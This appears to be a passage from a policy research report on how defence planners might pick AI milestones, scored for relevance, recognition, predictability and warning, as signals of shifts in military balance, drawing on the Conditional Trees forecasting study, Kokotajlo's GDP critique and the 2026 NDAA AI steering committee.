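It can be hard to tell when a milestone has been reached. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make planners who expected AGI to take a long time revise their assumptions: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. An outside examiner could test for the first much more easily than for the second. Official announcements of "super intelligence" don't show that a milestone has been reached either. When the Pentagon renamed its AI office, it said that the mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief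 AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

A milestone should be predictable because planners need to know roughly when the balance will shift. "The conventional balance will shift three years after superintelligence" may be a good judgement about war, but a planner can't put a date on the shift unless someone can estimate when superintelligence will arrive.

### Putting a number on relevance

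Forecasters can measure relevance by how much uncertainty the news would remove. For an event with probability *p*, the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)

The variance is zero when the forecaster is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the chances are even. The hypothetical forecaster who assigned a probability of 0.34 to a balance shift by 2035 starts with a variance of 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.224.

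Now suppose this forecaster learns at the end of 2030 whether human-level AI has arrived. If it has (probability 0.6), the chance of a shift becomes 0.5 and the variance 0.25. If it has not, the chance becomes 0.1 and the variance 0.09. The expected variance after the news is

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.186

so the news removes about 0.038 on average. The same calculation for superintelligence, with the earlier probabilities, gives a much larger reduction:

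| News at the end of 2030 | Chance that the answer is yes | Chance of a shift if yes | Chance of a shift if no | Expected variance after the news | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has human-level AI arrived? | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.038 |
| Has superintelligence arrived? | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.134 | 0.091 |

News about superintelligence would remove about 40 percent of the variance, and news about human-level AI about 17 percent. If the milestone has probability *q*, and the chance of a shift is *a* with it and *b* without it, the reduction is

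*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)²

A milestone is therefore most informative when its arrival is uncertain and would make a large difference. Superintelligence does well because the difference between *a* and *b* is so large. But if its probability by 2030 were only 0.02, with the same difference, the reduction would be about 0.008, less than a quarter of the figure for human-level AI. So a milestone that almost certainly won't arrive by the forecast's deadline is a poor choice, even if its effect would be large.

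The two pieces of news also overlap. Learning both would remove 0.092 of the variance, hardly more than learning about superintelligence alone. In this example, human-level AI without superintelligence raises the chance of a shift only from 0.1 to 0.2, so human-level AI seems important mostly because superintelligence might come with it.

### "Conditional Trees"

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried this kind of measurement on real forecasters. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, about the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defined as AI reducing the population to below 5,000. Interviewees named earlier events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the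 probability of the final outcome along each branch.

The researchers turned the ideas into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each one. Their forecasts helped the researchers choose 13 questions, including two popular ones from forecasting sites, for a longer survey of the same superforecasters and 11 experts. The researchers later added two questions of their own for the superforecasters only. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of extinction if the answer was yes.

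The study measured uncertainty with entropy instead of variance:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A question's score is the percentage of a forecaster's entropy that its answer would remove on average. Applied to the invented example, this measure gives about 15 percent for human-level AI and 32 percent for superintelligence, so the order is the same. The real scores were mostly much lower:

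| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI kill over a million people unintentionally, followed by an ineffective response? | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, do AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money? | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years before 2030? | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2030, do governments put AI into nuclear weapons control, or do nuclear experts worry about it? | 0.68% | Not asked |
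| By 2030, is there an AI arms race without a single dominant power or company? | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| Does AI reach parity with human intelligence before 2040? | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2070, is there still no AGI that shows good signs of being aligned? | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The question about parity with human intelligence is the closest to AGI. The superforecasters gave it a 53 percent chance and the experts 60 percent. If it happened, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk would barely change, while the experts' would rise by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the milestone was fairly informative for the experts but almost useless for the superforecasters. Similarly, the two groups in METR's pilot study remained far apart on the consequences even when they assumed a large acceleration in AI research.

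*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which reports on another of the institute's projects, supports the same conclusion. The sceptics' most informative questions tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI, while the concerned group's tended to concern alignment. A defence ministry whose staff disagree about AI should expect them to find different milestones informative too. News that AI has reached AGI may satisfy officials who already expected it to transform war, while the others wait for evidence of a specific military capability, such as finding a submarine.

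These scores are weak evidence about any particular question. Between four and six experts answered each one, and nearly all of them had started out worried about extinction. One superforecaster gave the question about voting and travel a 0.5 percent chance of resolving yes, but said that a yes would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. That answer accounts for most of the group's high score. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two questions differed significantly. The scores also concern extinction rather than the military balance, so an arms race could still matter a great deal to a war over Taiwan despite its low score.

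Two broader results are firmer. The superforecasters found the study's own questions about 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular forecasting-site questions with similar dates (*p* = 0.025). The popular questions were at a disadvantage because people had chosen them for their interest, not as clues to extinction. Still, the result suggests that a military forecaster should not simply choose the AGI question with the most followers. The experts also found the questions about 2040 to 2070 much more informative than those about 2030, with average scores of 5.9 and 0.63 percent (*p* = 0.043). The superforecasters' averages, 1.5 and 1.2 percent, did not clearly differ.

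A ministry could use the same interviews to study a question other than extinction, such as whether an American carrier group could still operate near Taiwan in 2035. McCaslin and colleagues consider the labour involved the method's main limitation, and suggest that future studies write only one or two questions per interview. Forecasters can also keep such questions open to the public. Metaculus' follow-up series, *Conditional Trees* (2024), pairs the extinction question with each of the four indicators the study found most informative.

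### More information, less warning

Signs of adoption are better evidence the later they appear, but later signs leave less time to act. The experts' preference for later questions points to the same difficulty.

Some invented costs make the conflict clearer. Suppose a balance shift would cost a country 5 units, and that preparations costing 2 units would prevent all of the harm. With no news about AI, the expected loss is 0.34 × 5 = 1.7, so preparing isn't worth the money. A government that prepares only if human-level AI arrives has an expected cost of

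0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

which saves 0.3. If it prepares only when superintelligence arrives, the cost is

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.143 × 5 = 1.1

which saves 0.6, because the government prepares less often for shifts that never come. But this assumes that it can still prepare in time. If preparations take three years and superintelligence shifts the balance within one, the better information saves nothing. The two policies are equally good if superintelligence leaves enough time in half of the cases and human-level AI always does.

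A government can use both milestones. It might start cheap preparations, such as designing quieter submarines, when human-level AI arrives, and delay expensive ones until it has better evidence. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments set triggers for reassessment in advance. They warn that annual reviews would be too slow if the most important abilities arrive in the late 2020s.

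### Economic growth and the point of no return

Some forecasters avoid the problem of recognising AI's arrival by watching the economy. One common definition of "transformative AI" is software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. Statisticians already measure growth, so this milestone is easy to recognise. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) argues that it does badly on relevance.

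Kokotajlo cared about the "point of no return", the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he expected the loss to be gradual. Better AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but different AI abilities might cause each, and each would have its own lag. He concluded that anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that the abilities and the lags are closely related.

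He gave several reasons why the point of no return might come first:

- Accelerating the whole economy requires AI that is cheaper than people in many jobs, while a single AI that costs a million dollars a day could be enough to steer a political faction.
- New products need factories, and they compete with established firms, while a war can be over in less time. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
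- In a cold war, great powers might keep their best AI to themselves, so that it never reaches the market.

Each of these also applies to the military balance, and a defence ministry would have even less reason than a company to sell its best AI.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was apparently still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. The example shows that a huge shift in power can come before any visible acceleration in growth. It is weaker evidence about how fast such a shift can happen, because the expansion took some two centuries. Kokotajlo also warned against relying heavily on such analogies.

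In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one commenter also challenged the example, preferring figures for individual countries and suggesting from population growth that things were already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, but thought most of his argument still held. That argument mostly holds for the military balance too. The conventional balance is a partial exception because it depends on factories, and a country whose industrial output doubles every year can build a great many drones.

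Another objection is that growth is concrete, while nobody can measure a point of no return. Kokotajlo answered that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. That is reasonable when deciding what to worry about, but less helpful to someone who needs to know whether an event has happened. People might recognise the point of no return only years later, and by definition a warning at that point would come too late.

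It works better as a deadline. For a state that faces a balance shift, the last useful moment to respond is

date of the shift − time needed to respond

In the invented rivalry, A can track most of B's submarines in 2034. If B needs four years to build quieter ones, it has to start by 2030, the year A reaches AGI. A milestone that arrives after 2030 fails the test of warning for this shift, however informative it is. If B could respond in one year by moving its patrols closer to home, a milestone in 2032 would be early enough.

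### Scores for each candidate

The table scores the main candidates on the four tests. The scores are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably put several of them a step higher or lower.

| Candidate | Relevance | Recognition | Predictability | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping access to defended networks | Good for the cyber balance, poor for the others | Good: examiners can test it on a network with defenders | Fair: hacking has a clear trend, evasion does not | Fair: attacks could follow within months |
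| Judging an adversary | Fair: matters most in a surprise campaign | Poor: most conditional advice is impossible to check | Poor: no trend to extend | Fair: commanders would be slow to trust it |
| Automated Coder | Fair: many steps away from a weapon | Fair: staff surveys give some evidence | Good: most inputs give a date within about four years | Good: comes early |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Fair, or good if broader abilities follow quickly | Poor for outsiders | Fair: several methods agree but share data | Good for conventional forces, fair for nuclear, poor for cyber |
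| AGI | Fair: helps everywhere, but most definitions omit production | Poor: people disagree over whether it has already arrived | Fair: many forecasts, decades apart | Fair for conventional forces, poor for cyber |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Good: includes weapons science | Fair: people can compare it with experts, one field at a time | Fair: depends on how fast AI improves itself | Fair, or poor if superintelligence follows within months |
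| Self-sufficient AI | Good for conventional forces | Good: mines, factories and robots are visible | Poor: estimates run from under ten years to fifty | Poor: robots would already be building weapons |
| Superintelligence | Good, above all for the nuclear balance | Poor: a developer could hide it | Poor: depends on all the earlier steps | Poor if it quickly finds new methods, fair if it has to build hardware |
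| Signs of adoption | Good for conventional forces, poor for cyber | Good for hardware, poor for software | Fair: budgets and delivery schedules help | Poor: comes late |
| Faster economic growth | Poor, except for industrial production | Good: official statistics | Fair: follows from other AI forecasts | Poor: comes late |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because some tests matter more than others. A government can still respond to a milestone it failed to predict, but it has to notice the milestone first. A "poor" for recognition is therefore worse than a "poor" for predictability, and it counts most heavily against superintelligence and the Superhuman AI Researcher. Giving outside examiners more access, such as METR had at Anthropic, could improve the Superhuman AI Researcher's recognition score.

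The comparison in the table also depends on how far apart the milestones are. If superintelligence comes decades after the Superhuman AI Researcher, automated research is a much weaker predictor of the nuclear balance, and the early warning it gives may be a false alarm.

Signs of adoption are easier to check in some countries than in others. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports on an audit of the office that has overseen the American military's responsible use of AI since 2022. In February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts. That figure is public, but the United States can't expect Chinese auditors to publish an equivalent. The figure is also hard to interpret, because too few overseers could mean that the Pentagon is adopting AI slowly, or that it is adopting AI quickly and checking it less.

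Forecasters can sometimes improve a milestone by combining conditions. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions are combinations, because a second condition adds information. One example is the milestone suggested earlier for the nuclear balance, superintelligence with a two-year lead. But adding the lead makes the milestone harder to recognise, because someone has to measure it, and Barnett and Scher list how to measure the United States' lead among their open research questions.

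### A Pentagon committee on advanced AI

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to study several of these questions. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the secretary of defense to establish the steering committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services.

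The committee must analyse how AI models and other technologies that could lead to AGI are forecast to develop over several time horizons. The law's list of technologies includes AI agents, brain-inspired computing, new chip designs and the infrastructure for running AI at scale. The committee must also assess how the technology, operations and doctrine of US adversaries might develop, including any attempt to build AGI. Its other tasks include studying how advanced AI would affect US commanders and finding ways to defend against an adversary's AI.

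An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have limited a Defense Department steering committee's threat analysis to adversaries' use of AGI. The final law covers "advanced artificial intelligence, including artificial general intelligence", although the headline of DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) still used the narrower term. The wider wording is better for forecasting because a committee that looked only at AGI could have ignored AI that was superhuman at breaking into networks but mediocre at everything else.

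The law doesn't define AGI or ask for dates, probabilities, or a forecast of any particular military balance. The committee could therefore meet every requirement with a report that says AGI is approaching and China wants it, without telling readers which military balance would shift or when.

The committee may also lack the means to do more. The law requires it to meet only once every three months and provides no dedicated staff or budget. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee had been established or had met. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon did not have to announce the committee's creation, so the lack of public signs is weak evidence that it was inactive. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans for the committee, emphasizing competition with China.

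The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part. The committee continues until the end of that year and could use the remaining eleven months to specify a military balance, define a milestone for it, and give the probability that the balance shifts if the milestone is reached and if it is not.
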